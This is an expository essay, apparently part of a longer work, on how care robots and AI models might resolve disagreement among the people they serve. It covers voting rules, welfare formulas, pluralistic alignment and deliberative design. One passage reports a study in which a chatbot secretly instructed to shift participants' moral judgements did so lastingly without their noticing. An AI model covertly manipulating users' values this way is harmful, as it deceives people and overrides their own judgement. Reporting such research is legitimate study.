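Letting users vote would give them more control, but it risks a tyranny of the majority. If 51% want the robot to follow a norm, the other 49% have to accept it. Requiring a larger majority protects more people from being outvoted, but it also favours whatever is already popular. Coggins and Steinert use John Stuart Mill's phrase "dead dogma" for popular ideas that nobody examines any more. One mild example they give is shaking hands, which spreads germs and obliges people to be touched even if they dislike it. A more serious example is racial segregation, which a majority of white Americans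 supported for much of the country's history.

A norm can also look popular because people who privately dislike it go along with it, thinking everyone else supports it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many American students disliked heavy drinking but wrongly believed their friends were comfortable with it. A robot that watched those students would infer that they approved of heavy drinking. It could also make the students' false belief harder to correct, because each of them would see one more apparent supporter of the norm. Surveys may have a similar problem. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes parents who hit their children partly because they fear the neighbours will think them weak, so a survey showing wide support for physical punishment may overstate how many people believe in it.

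People may know they want to drop a norm and still keep following it because habit is easier. Coggins and Steinert describe a company whose staff sincerely believe in treating male and female managers equally. When asked to design a robot that gives instructions, the staff recommend a masculine voice, since people tend to hear masculine voices as more authoritative. The robot reinforces the habit the staff want to lose. If they give it a feminine voice, some of them may resent taking orders from it without realising why.

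Norms also go out of date, sometimes within weeks, as handshakes did at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. A robot trained on old children's stories may pick up ideas about parenting that few parents still hold. Continual updating helps, but early in a change, a person abandoning a norm looks the same as a person breaking it. When the first executive came to work in jeans, a robot could not have known whether this was bad manners or the start of a change in office dress norms. A robot therefore holds the community back if it adapts slowly and copies people's lapses if it adapts quickly.

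Finally, robots can change the norms they were built to follow. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot that has a nurse's bedside manner but cannot give medicine. Patients have to remember not to ask it for painkillers, and nurses have to learn not to leave it alone with a patient for long. People may come to accept these habits, and the idea that a machine is good enough company for someone who is ill, without ever deciding that the change was an improvement.

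Most of these examples are invented, and Coggins and Steinert do not measure how often the problems occur. Research on people supports some of the mechanisms, especially pluralistic ignorance. It is less certain whether a robot would make the problems noticeably worse, since one more apparent supporter may have little effect among forty human ones.

### What the remedies leave unsolved

Coggins and Steinert do not want researchers to give up on robots that follow norms. They recommend drawing on social science and political theory, retraining robots on current material, and involving users in the design, including people from marginalised groups. They acknowledge that technical measures alone cannot solve many of the troubles. The right-hand column of the table gives an assessment of what would remain.

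| Trouble | Proposed remedy | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bias | Include marginalised groups in the design | Groups that nobody thought to invite, and norms that really do conflict |
| Paternalism | Use principles from political theory that protect people's choices | Somebody still has to choose and apply the principles |
| Tyranny of the majority | The same principles, and a hearing for minorities | A minority can be heard and still lose every time |
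| Pluralistic ignorance | Ask in focus groups whether people truly endorse a norm | People may keep pretending in front of their neighbours |
| Paths of least resistance | Study how communities abandon bad norms | The robot must still either repeat the habit or annoy people |
| Outdated norms | Update the robot continually | Telling a lapse from the start of a new norm |
| Norm change caused by robots | Update the robot continually | The robot adapts to the change even if it is for the worse |

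Private questionnaires would probably reveal pluralistic ignorance better than focus groups, and publishing the results might help end it by showing the students that their friends disliked heavy drinking too. Updating a robot's norms is a weaker remedy when robots cause the change. If patients stop expecting sympathy because the robot is bad at it, a robot that keeps learning from those patients will no longer treat sympathy as the norm.

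### When a robot is anchored to the past

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study what happens when AI follows values that people are leaving behind. Everyone in their simulated population has a personal AI assistant, which keeps a running estimate of its user's values:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × the user's current values

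The number λ sets how quickly the assistant updates. The assistant in turn pulls the user towards its estimate, with a strength α:

change in the user's values due to the assistant = α × (estimate − the user's current values)

Users also adjust to their circumstances, at a rate *w*, and are influenced by their neighbours and by chance. Suppose circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, and leave out the neighbours and chance. The equations then imply that the user's values trail behind the ones that would suit the new circumstances by

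lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + α / λ)

With no pull from the assistant, the lag is *v* / *w*. If the assistant pulls as strongly as it updates (α = λ), the lag doubles, and if it pulls five times as strongly as it updates, the lag is six times *v* / *w*. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that AI closely tied to people's past values can lock them into values that no longer serve them, and that more adaptive systems would reduce this risk. They also describe a "trust trap", in which people in the model use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so a user and an assistant can fall out of date together without the user noticing a reason to stop using it.

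The pull is an assumption of the model, not a finding. It also assumes that some set of values fits the circumstances best, so lagging behind is a loss almost by definition. If a care home were growing more callous because it was short of staff, a robot that kept to the home's earlier norms might do some good. Tomašev and colleagues themselves accept that resisting social change can be morally necessary.

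### Do machines change people's judgements?

Experiments give some evidence that a robot can affect what people consider acceptable, even by asking a clarifying question. When someone gives an ambiguous order, many robots ask what the person means before checking whether the order is acceptable. Such a robot, if told to punch Sean, may ask which Sean, implying that it would be willing to punch one of them.

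In *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018) asked 47 Americans to imagine a robot in front of two important laboratory computers. The participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined telling it to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Their average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.83. The study had no control group, so simply thinking about the idea twice might have made it seem less shocking.

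Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, added a control group and used videos of a real robot, the child-sized humanoid Pepper. Of the 58 American participants, half watched a video in which a person told Pepper to knock over a computer and Pepper asked which one. The other half watched the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Ratings of how permissible it would be to knock over a computer rose about one standard deviation more in the first group (95% credible interval roughly 0.5 to 1.6), which is a large effect for such a short video.

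Jackson and Williams point out that the person's order, rather than the robot's question, might have caused the change. Participants might also have decided that the computers were not valuable, without changing their minds about damaging other people's property. The study measured opinions straight after the video, so it can't show whether the effect lasted or whether anyone would have behaved differently.

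Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, looked for longer-lasting effects, using a chatbot instead of a robot. In their final sample, 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to raise low ratings and lower high ones, and had neutral conversations about the others.

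Among the 26 people in the analysis who had given low ratings, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 two weeks later. Among the 47 who had given high ratings, it fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and was 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts in the neutral conversations did not change significantly. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that the participants had not noticed the persuasion.

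One reason for caution is that extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people give them again, which is also the direction in which the chatbot was pushing them. The neutral condition was a poor check on this because its ratings began near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. A care robot whose maker wanted to change residents' opinions might therefore succeed. But the study tested deliberate persuasion, so it provides little evidence about a robot that merely sets an example.

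### Ten residents and one lounge

Knowing exactly what everyone wants does not settle what a robot should do when people want different things. For example, a robot might be able to play music in a care home's only lounge, where six of the ten residents want music in the morning and four want quiet.

Under majority rule, the six get music every morning. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, study ways to avoid this when a group makes many decisions. Their basic requirement is that a subgroup whose members always agree should get at least its proportional share of the decisions, rounded down. The six are 60% of the residents, so their share is 4.2 mornings in seven, and the other four residents' share is 2.8. This guarantees at least four mornings of music and two of quiet, and leaves one morning unassigned.

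One of the rules they study, Sequential Phragmén, decides day by day. It can be understood as keeping a running total for each person of the decisions that went their way. Each morning's decision adds one unit, split equally among the people who wanted the chosen option, and the robot picks the option that would leave its supporters with the lower running totals.

| Morning | Charge per person if music | Charge per person if quiet | Choice |
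|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.25 | Music |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | Quiet |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Music |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie; here, music |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Quiet |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.75 | Music |
| 7 | 0.83 | 0.75 | Quiet |

Over the week, residents get four mornings of music and three of quiet. Some other rules give stronger guarantees, but they require knowing in advance how many decisions there will be, or even what everyone will want each time. In a care home, where residents come and go, a day-by-day rule is more practical.

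Chandak and colleagues also tried sharing decisions among countries. They trained a model of each country's preferences on answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and let the models vote. Unless the countries already had very similar preferences, proportional voting rules satisfied them more equally than a single model trained on everyone's pooled answers did.

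Neither majority rule nor a rota takes account of how much people care. Suppose that, compared with a quiet morning, music is worth 1 to each of the six but costs each of the four 3, perhaps because it interferes with their hearing aids. The change in the total is then

6 × 1 − 4 × 3 = −6

A robot that maximised the total would never play music. If the losses were 1.5 each, gains and losses would balance, and if they were any smaller, the robot would play music every day. Adding the numbers makes sense only if one resident's loss of 3 is three times as large as another's gain of 1. Nobody can observe that directly, and residents who know how the robot decides have a reason to exaggerate. The robot could watch who leaves when the music starts, but it would overlook anyone who cannot leave without help.

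Another approach is to look after whoever is worst off. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe a family of formulas that runs from maximising the average to protecting the worst-off person:

welfare = (average of *u*^(1 − *a*))^(1 / (1 − *a*))

Here *u* is how well off each person is, and *a* sets how much inequality counts. At *a* = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as *a* grows it approaches the lowest value of *u*. At *a* = 1, where the formula as written would divide by zero, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten values.

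Suppose now that music lowers the well-being of the four by only 1 each, and that everyone is at 2 on a quiet morning. With music, six people are at 3 and four are at 1. The average rises to 2.2, so music wins at *a* = 0, but the geometric mean falls to 1.93, so quiet wins at *a* = 1, as it does when only the worst-off person counts. If everyone had started at 4 instead, with the same gains and losses, music would raise the geometric mean to 4.08 and win at *a* = 1 too. To use such a formula, someone has to judge how well off each resident is overall, as well as how much the music matters to them.

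The table applies each rule to the original case, in which the four lose 3 each.

| Rule | Mornings of music in a week | What it assumes about comparing residents |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 7 | Every preference counts the same, however strong |
| Shares in proportion | 4 | The same, and one morning is as good as another |
| Largest total | 0 | Gains and losses fit on one scale for everyone |
| Best for the worst-off | 0 | We can tell who is worse off than whom |
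| Separate rooms | 7, in one room | Nothing, if both rooms are equally good |

Separate rooms may suit all ten, and a manager should look for a solution like this before choosing a voting rule. But the home would need a second, equally pleasant room and staff to help people get there, and friends who disagree about music would have to sit apart. Headphones might work for some of the six, but not for those who like to sing along.

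Majority rule has a further problem when there are more than two options. Suppose four residents prefer music to quiet and quiet to television, three prefer quiet to television and television to music, and three prefer television to music and music to quiet. Music then beats quiet by seven votes to three, quiet beats television by seven to three, and television beats music by six to four. Whatever the robot does, a majority would rather it did something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the study of such rules to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule that uses only people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Rules that also compare how much people gain and lose can avoid this result, but those comparisons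 are hard to make in the lounge.

### Weighing reasons instead of votes

Most robots that adapt to people adapt to one person at a time. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) notes that a robot serving several people has to learn what each person values and resolve the conflicts. It suggests that the robot keep some hierarchy of control or ownership. In a care home, that hierarchy would probably put the staff first.

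Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose that the robot weigh people's reasons. In their example, a robot is testing how frail an older patient is, and the patient and a caregiver disagree about whether to repeat a test. Each reason has a strength between 0 and 1 and either supports or attacks an option. The robot can add what it has observed, such as a risk of falling. It takes the total strength of an option's supporters minus that of its attackers, *E*, and adjusts the option's starting score *s*:

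if *E* is positive: final score = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *E*² / (1 + *E*²)

if *E* is zero or negative: final score = *s* − *s* × *E*² / (1 + *E*²)

Suppose repeating the test and stopping both start with a score of 0.5. The caregiver argues that the first result was unreliable (strength 0.5), the patient says the test feels unsafe (0.6), and the robot has noticed the patient wobble (0.4). For repeating the test, *E* = 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.5, and the score falls to 0.4. If the same reasons count the opposite way for stopping, its score rises to 0.6, and the robot stops. These strengths are invented, but someone would also have to supply them in a real system.

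Unlike a vote, this method lets people see which reason decided the matter and challenge it. It could also help with the lounge, where someone whose hearing aid turns music into noise has a better reason than someone with a mild taste for Mozart. But setting the strengths still requires comparing one person's concerns with another's. Adding a supporting argument can also only help an option, so a caregiver who thinks of five reasons has an advantage over a patient who can express just one. Civit and colleagues illustrate the method with this case and vary the strengths to see how the outcome changes, but they have not yet shown that patients would find its decisions fair.

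### Three kinds of pluralism for AI models

AI researchers have also looked for ways to represent disagreement in a model instead of settling it. Sorensen and colleagues describe three approaches, developed mainly for language models such as chatbots.

An *Overton pluralistic* model gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. If asked whether a lounge should have music in the morning, the model would present the case for music, the case for quiet and perhaps a few compromises. A *steerable* model can adopt a particular outlook on request, such as that of someone who loves quiet. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in some population do. If 60% of the residents favour music, it recommends music 60% of the time.

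Each kind requires someone to make a choice. For the first, someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a badly drawn range can give a foolish view the same standing as a sound one. For the second, someone must decide which outlooks are allowed and who does the steering. For the third, someone must choose the population, since the residents, their families and the whole country might give different percentages. A harmful opinion would also appear in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

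Ordinary training seems to work against the third kind. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which, as LaCroix notes, tends to smooth over differences between groups. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models before and after such training and found that the trained version nearly always matched the spread of people's survey answers less well. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 is a perfect match. These models are now several generations old, but robots' models may have a similar problem, since the 16 that Shen and colleagues tested also varied less than people did in judging intrusions on privacy.

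Chatbots can achieve the first kind of pluralism fairly easily. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), some researchers think ordinary training is compatible with it, because longer answers usually include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training even a single small model to do it directly. The reader then takes what is useful and ignores the rest.

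A robot in the lounge can describe several options aloud, but it can carry out only one at a time because the music is either on or off. Residents who wanted a different option can't ignore the result. If the robot keeps discussing the options, the room stays without music, and the four who don't want music get their way by default. Turning the volume down halfway is also a single action, and it might please nobody. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) similarly argue in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* that because AI agents carry out many steps, pluralism also has to govern how they resolve conflicts along the way and when they bring in a person.

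The other two kinds carry over to actions more easily, but neither solves the problem of the lounge. A steerable robot could follow the six or the four, but it would still need a way to choose between them. A distributional robot could play music each morning with a probability of 0.6. On average this gives the same shares as a rota, but about one week in 36 would have music every day (0.6⁷ ≈ 0.028). Random choice is also plainly wrong for some decisions. If one person in ten thought it fine to enter an occupied bathroom without knocking, a robot should not do so one time in ten.

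Ratto and colleagues propose that a system represent people's roles, including their responsibilities and authority, instead of a list of opinions. In the lounge, a nurse who knows that one resident becomes agitated by noise would count differently from a visitor who likes jazz. A vote would leave out this information. But someone has to decide how much weight each role deserves, which Ratto and colleagues recognise as a policy question. They have not yet tested the design in practice.

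A robot can keep part of the first kind of pluralism by being open about the disagreement. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that the important part of pluralism is keeping real conflicts of value visible, which producing varied answers does not guarantee. When the robot puts the music on, it could say that four people asked for quiet and will get their turn tomorrow. This would give the four some comfort and remind the six that not everyone agrees with them.

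Residents can take turns getting their way when the same choice comes up every morning. But if they disagree about whether to give away the old piano, the robot cannot split the decision between them by day, and those who lose the vote will have no later chance to get the piano back.

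## Deciding by deliberation among the people affected

The residents could talk about the piano before they vote on it. One might explain that she plays it when her son visits, and another might say that he can't get past it in his wheelchair. Someone who had considered it clutter might then suggest moving it to the dining room. If the residents had only voted, they would have learned how many of them wanted the piano gone, but not that the main problem was where it stood.

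A procedural approach applies this idea to robots by having the people affected choose a robot's values through a fair process, without a list drawn up beforehand. Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, defend a version based on the work of the economist Amartya Sen. They agree with critics that value sensitive design gives designers no way to choose between conflicting values, but they don't want to solve this problem with Martha Nussbaum's list or anyone else's. If philosophers, companies or funders rank the values, they decide for the people who will live with the result, which Cenci and Cawthorne consider paternalistic even when the values are good.

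They don't think surveys solve the problem either. A survey adds up what people already prefer, and nobody has to give a reason or listen to one. In a deliberative workshop, local people, officials, businesses and engineers would question one another's reasons, make trade-offs and agree on a ranking. Because engineers would take part from the start, they could say at once if they couldn't build what someone proposed.

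Sen doesn't expect discussion to remove all disagreement. He describes three children who quarrel over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one is poor and has no other toys, and one made it. Each has a serious claim, and impartial people could still disagree about who should get it. On Cenci and Cawthorne's reading of Sen, a value is objective enough to act on if it survives open discussion among people who see the matter from different positions.

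This is hard to reconcile with their hope for a shared ranking. They say that one emerges from small face-to-face workshops, but if three children can have good claims to one flute, a workshop could end with three well-argued rankings for one robot. The participants would still need a rule for that case. They might also agree on something unfair, such as letting the robot ignore a confused man who calls for it all night. Discussion makes that less likely, since somebody may speak up for him, but he is safer if the right to an answer is not negotiable.

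### A medical drone in the Peruvian Amazon

Cenci and Cawthorne discuss a cargo drone that the humanitarian organisation WeRobotics flew between the city of Pucallpa and the remote village of Masisea. It carried medical supplies and blood samples that otherwise went by river boat. The drone was cheaper than the boat and could cut the wait for a diagnosis from as much as 28 hours to a few hours.

Cenci and Cawthorne identified the values behind the drone from WeRobotics' mission statement and its declared support for the United Nations' development goals. They ranked physical welfare first, then material welfare and economic efficiency, then environmental sustainability. They redesigned the drone on paper to serve these values better. With a combustion engine instead of electric motors, it could fly twice as fast, though it would pollute more than the original (but still less than the boat).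 Local manufacture and a human operator would bring skilled jobs to the area, and modular parts would be easier to replace or recycle. A team that put the environment first would presumably have kept the electric motors.

Neither version came from deliberation with the villagers. WeRobotics adapted a standard drone made in the United States, and its technical report describes no attempt to find out what local people valued. Cenci and Cawthorne acknowledge that their redesign also relies on the company's values alone. They only propose workshops, so the case illustrates the problem but gives no evidence that deliberation would solve it.

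They do suggest what the villagers might have raised. A drone service would reduce boat operators' income, and in a village where 80% of people depended on the boats, it could leave most of them without a living. Officials might also decide that a place with drones no longer needed a road or a bridge, which the villagers might have preferred. A workshop on how to build the best drone would have missed these points. Participants need to be able to ask whether they want the machine at all, and a care home that consults its residents only after signing the contract has already made that decision for them.

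### Seven steps and who controls them

A care home that wanted its residents, staff and visitors to decide how a new robot should behave could go through these steps:

| Step | Who holds most of the power | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the people affected | Whoever draws up the list, often the buyer or design team | The list omits night staff, visitors or people with dementia |
| Show them concrete scenarios | Whoever writes the scenarios | People react only to problems the writer thought of |
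| Exchange reasons | The chair and the most confident speakers | Residents defer to staff they depend on |
| Rank the values, or divide up the decisions | Whoever chooses the rule for deciding | The group votes on something that is one person's business |
| Turn the results into behaviour | Engineers and the people who pay them | "Respect privacy" becomes a setting that changes little |
| Test the robot | Whoever defines success | The robot passes because it saves time, though residents dislike it |
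| Reopen the decision | Whoever can call a review | Nobody has to answer a complaint |

Scenarios are necessary because most people have never lived with a robot, and few could say in the abstract how much privacy they would give up for safety. Lehoux, Gauthier and colleagues (2014), in *Examining the ethical and social issues of health technology design*, planned to use video clips and short stories about technologies that might appear within 25 years, including some for old age. Forty members of the public would discuss them in four workshops, and another 25 people would then join an online forum. A good story gives people a dilemma they can imagine facing, but it can also steer their discussion. A group will probably talk about falls if every story about an old man and his robot ends with one.

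The next step, exchanging reasons, can work despite a fair amount of conflict. Lehoux and colleagues cite a study of 179 people in Pittsburgh who discussed online what to do about underused schools. Disagreement did not generally lower participants' opinion of the process, and the researchers suggested testing the use of a devil's advocate. But those participants were strangers who could argue without consequences, whereas a resident who contradicts a carer in the morning may need that carer to wash her in the evening. Residents should therefore probably meet without staff first and choose someone to present their objections.

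Dividing up decisions is often easier than ranking values. Residents don't have to agree on how much privacy matters if each can decide whether the robot may enter their own room.

### Twenty-three people and a robot escort

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, carried out something like the first three steps at a Swiss nursing home. The planned robot would find residents, remind them about therapy, walk them to the therapy room and hand them over. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews of 30 to 45 minutes, people said what mattered to them in each task, then picked the three most important values from 14 cards. The researchers also held two 90-minute focus groups, and in the one for residents they demonstrated possible interactions with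 a real robot.

They identified 22 values, eight of which were not on the cards. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety. Autonomy ranked much lower, but that is weak evidence that it matters less. Zhong and Schmiedel point out that it came up mainly when people discussed refusing therapy, whereas safety was relevant to the whole journey. Residents also made up less than a quarter of the participants, so the counts probably reflect the concerns of staff more than those of residents.

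A designer could learn more from the points on which people disagreed:

| Situation | What people wanted | Resolution that Zhong and Schmiedel propose |
|---|---|---|
| A resident refuses therapy | Every group except the residents wanted some encouragement first; all agreed that the resident decides | Explain the benefits, accept the refusal and tell staff |
| A resident wants to go back alone | Residents wanted the choice; caregivers feared accidents and having to search for people | Negotiate, accept the decision and tell staff |
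| The robot makes conversation | Residents were willing to share their hobbies and old jobs; relatives wanted family matters left out | Talk about the present unless the resident brings up something personal |
| The robot notices that a resident is unwell | Staff wanted to know; residents expected confidentiality | Ask the resident before passing it on |

The relatives' objection shows why it helps to include people who won't use the robot. A designer who consulted only residents might have given the robot their family histories to make its small talk friendlier.

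Two of the resolutions rely on telling staff, which may undo some of the freedom they give residents. A woman who is allowed to walk back alone may feel she has gained little if a carer joins her a minute later. The participants had little chance to discuss this with one another, because most staff and residents met separately. They agreed that residents may refuse therapy, but the researchers worked out the remaining compromises themselves. Zhong and Schmiedel leave turning the values into features to later work, so their study has not yet changed a robot.

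They do describe another study that led to a technical change. Kim and colleagues asked caregivers and medical staff whether a robot should film an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff worried more about the person's dignity, while caregivers thought they needed to watch. The answers informed software that analyses how the person's joints move, so the robot doesn't have to store the footage. Older people might have asked for something different, such as a cord to pull.

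### What participation changed in a Danish care home

The Danish project SMOOTH came closer to a finished robot. Fischer, Seibt and colleagues explain in *Integrative Social Robotics Hands-On* that the team was developing it for a care home in Køge, where it would carry laundry and rubbish, serve water to prevent dehydration, and guide residents. An observer spent 24 hours in the home. The team then held interviews, focus groups and prototyping workshops with residents and staff, and met local officials.

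The team learned that none of the residents drank water, that few could have managed a plain glass, and that their carers already knew what each person liked to drink and from which cup. They therefore changed the robot's jobs to serving coffee between meals and encouraging residents to sit together instead of going to their rooms. These jobs fit the home better, but encouraging residents to sit together also brings in a view of the good life, since some may go to their rooms because they like it there.

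Other requests ran into technical limits and costs. One resident asked for longer walks with the robot, but the team did not expect it to work outdoors and restricted it to guiding people inside. In an early sketch, the robot carried drinks on a front tray and faced the people it served. The later design has the tray at the back, so the robot turns away from them. A front tray would have partly blocked the laser scanner the robot uses to navigate, and a second scanner would have cost about €5,000.

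Participation therefore changed the robot's tasks, though the budget determined at least one thing that residents would notice every day. Fischer and colleagues also admit that the project seems to start from the staff's work. If the residents had been asked at the beginning what they wanted from a robot, they might have chosen three quite different jobs.

Fischer and colleagues then reviewed the plans using Integrative Social Robotics, an approach proposed by the philosopher Johanna Seibt. Developers who follow it design the interaction and treat the robot as a means to it. They involve every relevant discipline throughout, consider how each interaction looks to the people in it and to society, keep adjusting it to its setting, and put values before usefulness. One rule of the approach is that social robots may do only what humans should do but cannot.

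SMOOTH appears to break that rule, since human carers already do all three jobs. Fischer and colleagues reply that "cannot" might include cases where there are too few staff, a shortage that 73% of Danish municipalities reported. The rule is deliberately vague so that developers have to argue about whether they need a robot at all. The review also found a problem with dignity, because residents might not want coffee from the machine that had just taken out the rubbish.

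In Seibt's approach, a team has to find the right ranking of values by working through the problem together, because it can't deduce the ranking from a theory. This is deliberation, but much of it takes place among experts. A philosopher noticed the problem with the rubbish, for example, though a resident might have stated it more directly.

Workshops also capture people's first impressions, which may not last. *The Design of On-Body Robots for Older Adults* (2025) cites 2021 guidelines for long-term co-design of social robots with older adults, and a 2023 method for designing a robot's behaviour in the place where people will use it. Someone who has had a robot on their corridor for a month can tell the engineers that its morning joke stopped being funny after three days.

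### A constitution from a thousand Americans

A care home can consult most of the people its robot affects, but the AI model that plans the robot's actions may run in thousands of other places. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to let a much larger public influence a language model. The project was a collaboration between the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which trains its Claude models with a written constitution that they use to judge their own answers.

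The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and region. On a website called Polis, participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and irrelevant suggestions, which left 275 statements.

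They did not simply take the most popular ones. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, and each statement received a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Group A had about 65% of the voters. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B agreed with a statement, about 76% of all voters would agree with it, but its score would be only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The cut-off turned out to be 0.723, so a statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85% in each to pass.

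The score partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process is a kind of majority rule, because group A could not outvote group B. But the software grouped people by their votes, and the score gives no special protection to a minority spread across both groups, such as people who use wheelchairs.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two constitutions shared roughly half their ideas. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and its principles more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The models did about equally well in language and mathematics,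 and people who compared them found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were.

This shows that a company can train a usable model on principles from the public. It is less clear how closely the model follows them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a particular principle.

The process also involved little deliberation. Participants could vote on one another's statements but not question the reasons behind them. The researchers made many of the important choices. They chose the 21 statements that started the process and matched the number of ideas in the final document to the number in Anthropic's. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution alone could not give the model that ability. They also left it to the model to resolve conflicts between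 principles, which is most of the difficulty for a robot.

Later consultations have included people from more countries but have not given them the final decision. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political, sexual or graphic content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of them into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, it adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not check the final proposals with the participants.

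In a follow-up, OpenAI had participants rate criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and let them add their own. Participants didn't see the criteria that others added, so they couldn't be persuaded by a good one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company is investing in this kind of public feedback. Anthropic staff led the writing of the company's current constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among the contributors and thanks colleagues and external reviewers.

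### Objections to deciding by discussion

A fair criticism of panels is that they are seldom representative. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, and could not balance the sample by race because their survey company did not track it. OpenAI required participants to read English. For a single ward, this is fairly easy to fix, because a home can approach every resident in person. For a robot on public pavements, a city could draw names at random and reserve places on the panel for people the robot is most likely to obstruct, including blind people and parents with prams. These groups can still be outvoted, so they also need some decisions that others can't make for them.

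People who can't join a discussion are harder to include. Several residents in Køge had dementia, so the SMOOTH team had to rely on others to describe their needs. A psychiatrist recommended a robot that looked like a person or an animal, since even people with severe dementia would probably recognise one. But carers, relatives and the two residents at a focus group preferred a robot that didn't look human. The team could have tested both designs and treated residents' reactions, such as waving the robot away every morning, as opinions, even if the residents couldn't give reasons for them.

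Consultation may also be for show. A company can invite people to choose a robot's name, photograph them doing it and change nothing else. Companies can make consultation more honest by saying beforehand which decisions are open, and afterwards what they changed and why they rejected the other suggestions. Participants can then see whether the changes they brought about were only cosmetic.

OpenAI's internal review amounts to a company veto, which has some justification because participants judged single answers and were not asked to consider whether a more permissive rule would help someone manipulate millions of people. A robot's maker similarly has to refuse a popular request that would make the arm unsafe. But a maker could also cite safety to reject a request that is merely inconvenient, so somebody outside the company should be able to examine its reasons. Outside scrutiny is not enough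 for some questions. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets is a matter for "legislatures, treaties, and democratic publics", whatever one company's chief executive thinks.

Deliberation takes time and money, which small companies and understaffed care homes lack. However, Fischer and colleagues estimated that three robots could save a Danish home with about 50 residents more than a million kroner a year, or roughly €135,000, if one type of robot could do all three jobs. The project has yet to demonstrate such a saving, but a home that expects anything close to it can afford a few afternoons of discussion and cover for the carers who attend. It can also deliberate only about decisions that are hard to reverse, and let people try out the rest.

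The most serious objection is that deciding by debate already favours one way of life. It suits people who like to argue, expect to be consulted and think that tradition needs a justification. A devout woman may believe that some questions are not hers to reopen, and a man raised to defer to his elders may find it shameful to contradict them in public. Cenci and Cawthorne defend their approach by appealing to agency, freedom and self-determination, which are themselves values, even though they present it as an alternative to fixed values.

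Defenders of deliberation could reply that every method of settling disagreement favours somebody, and that deliberation at least lets people criticise the method. The group can decide to let the eldest resident choose the music, and can change its mind next year. Organisers can also rely less on debate by letting people send a representative, write a note, or try the robot and say no. These replies are good, but they do not make the procedure neutral. A man who defers to his elders still has to live under an arrangement that treats deference as one option among several, and he may feel that this is already a loss.

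### Disputing a ward robot's routine

Some problems will appear only once the robot is at work, however well people deliberate beforehand. Opinions also change, and OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many teams consulting the public about AI saw views shift often, sometimes from one day to the next. A robot's values are contestable if the people it affects can find out why it did something, stop it, and get the rule changed or hear a good reason for keeping it. Contestability also gives some protection to people who took no part in the original discussion.

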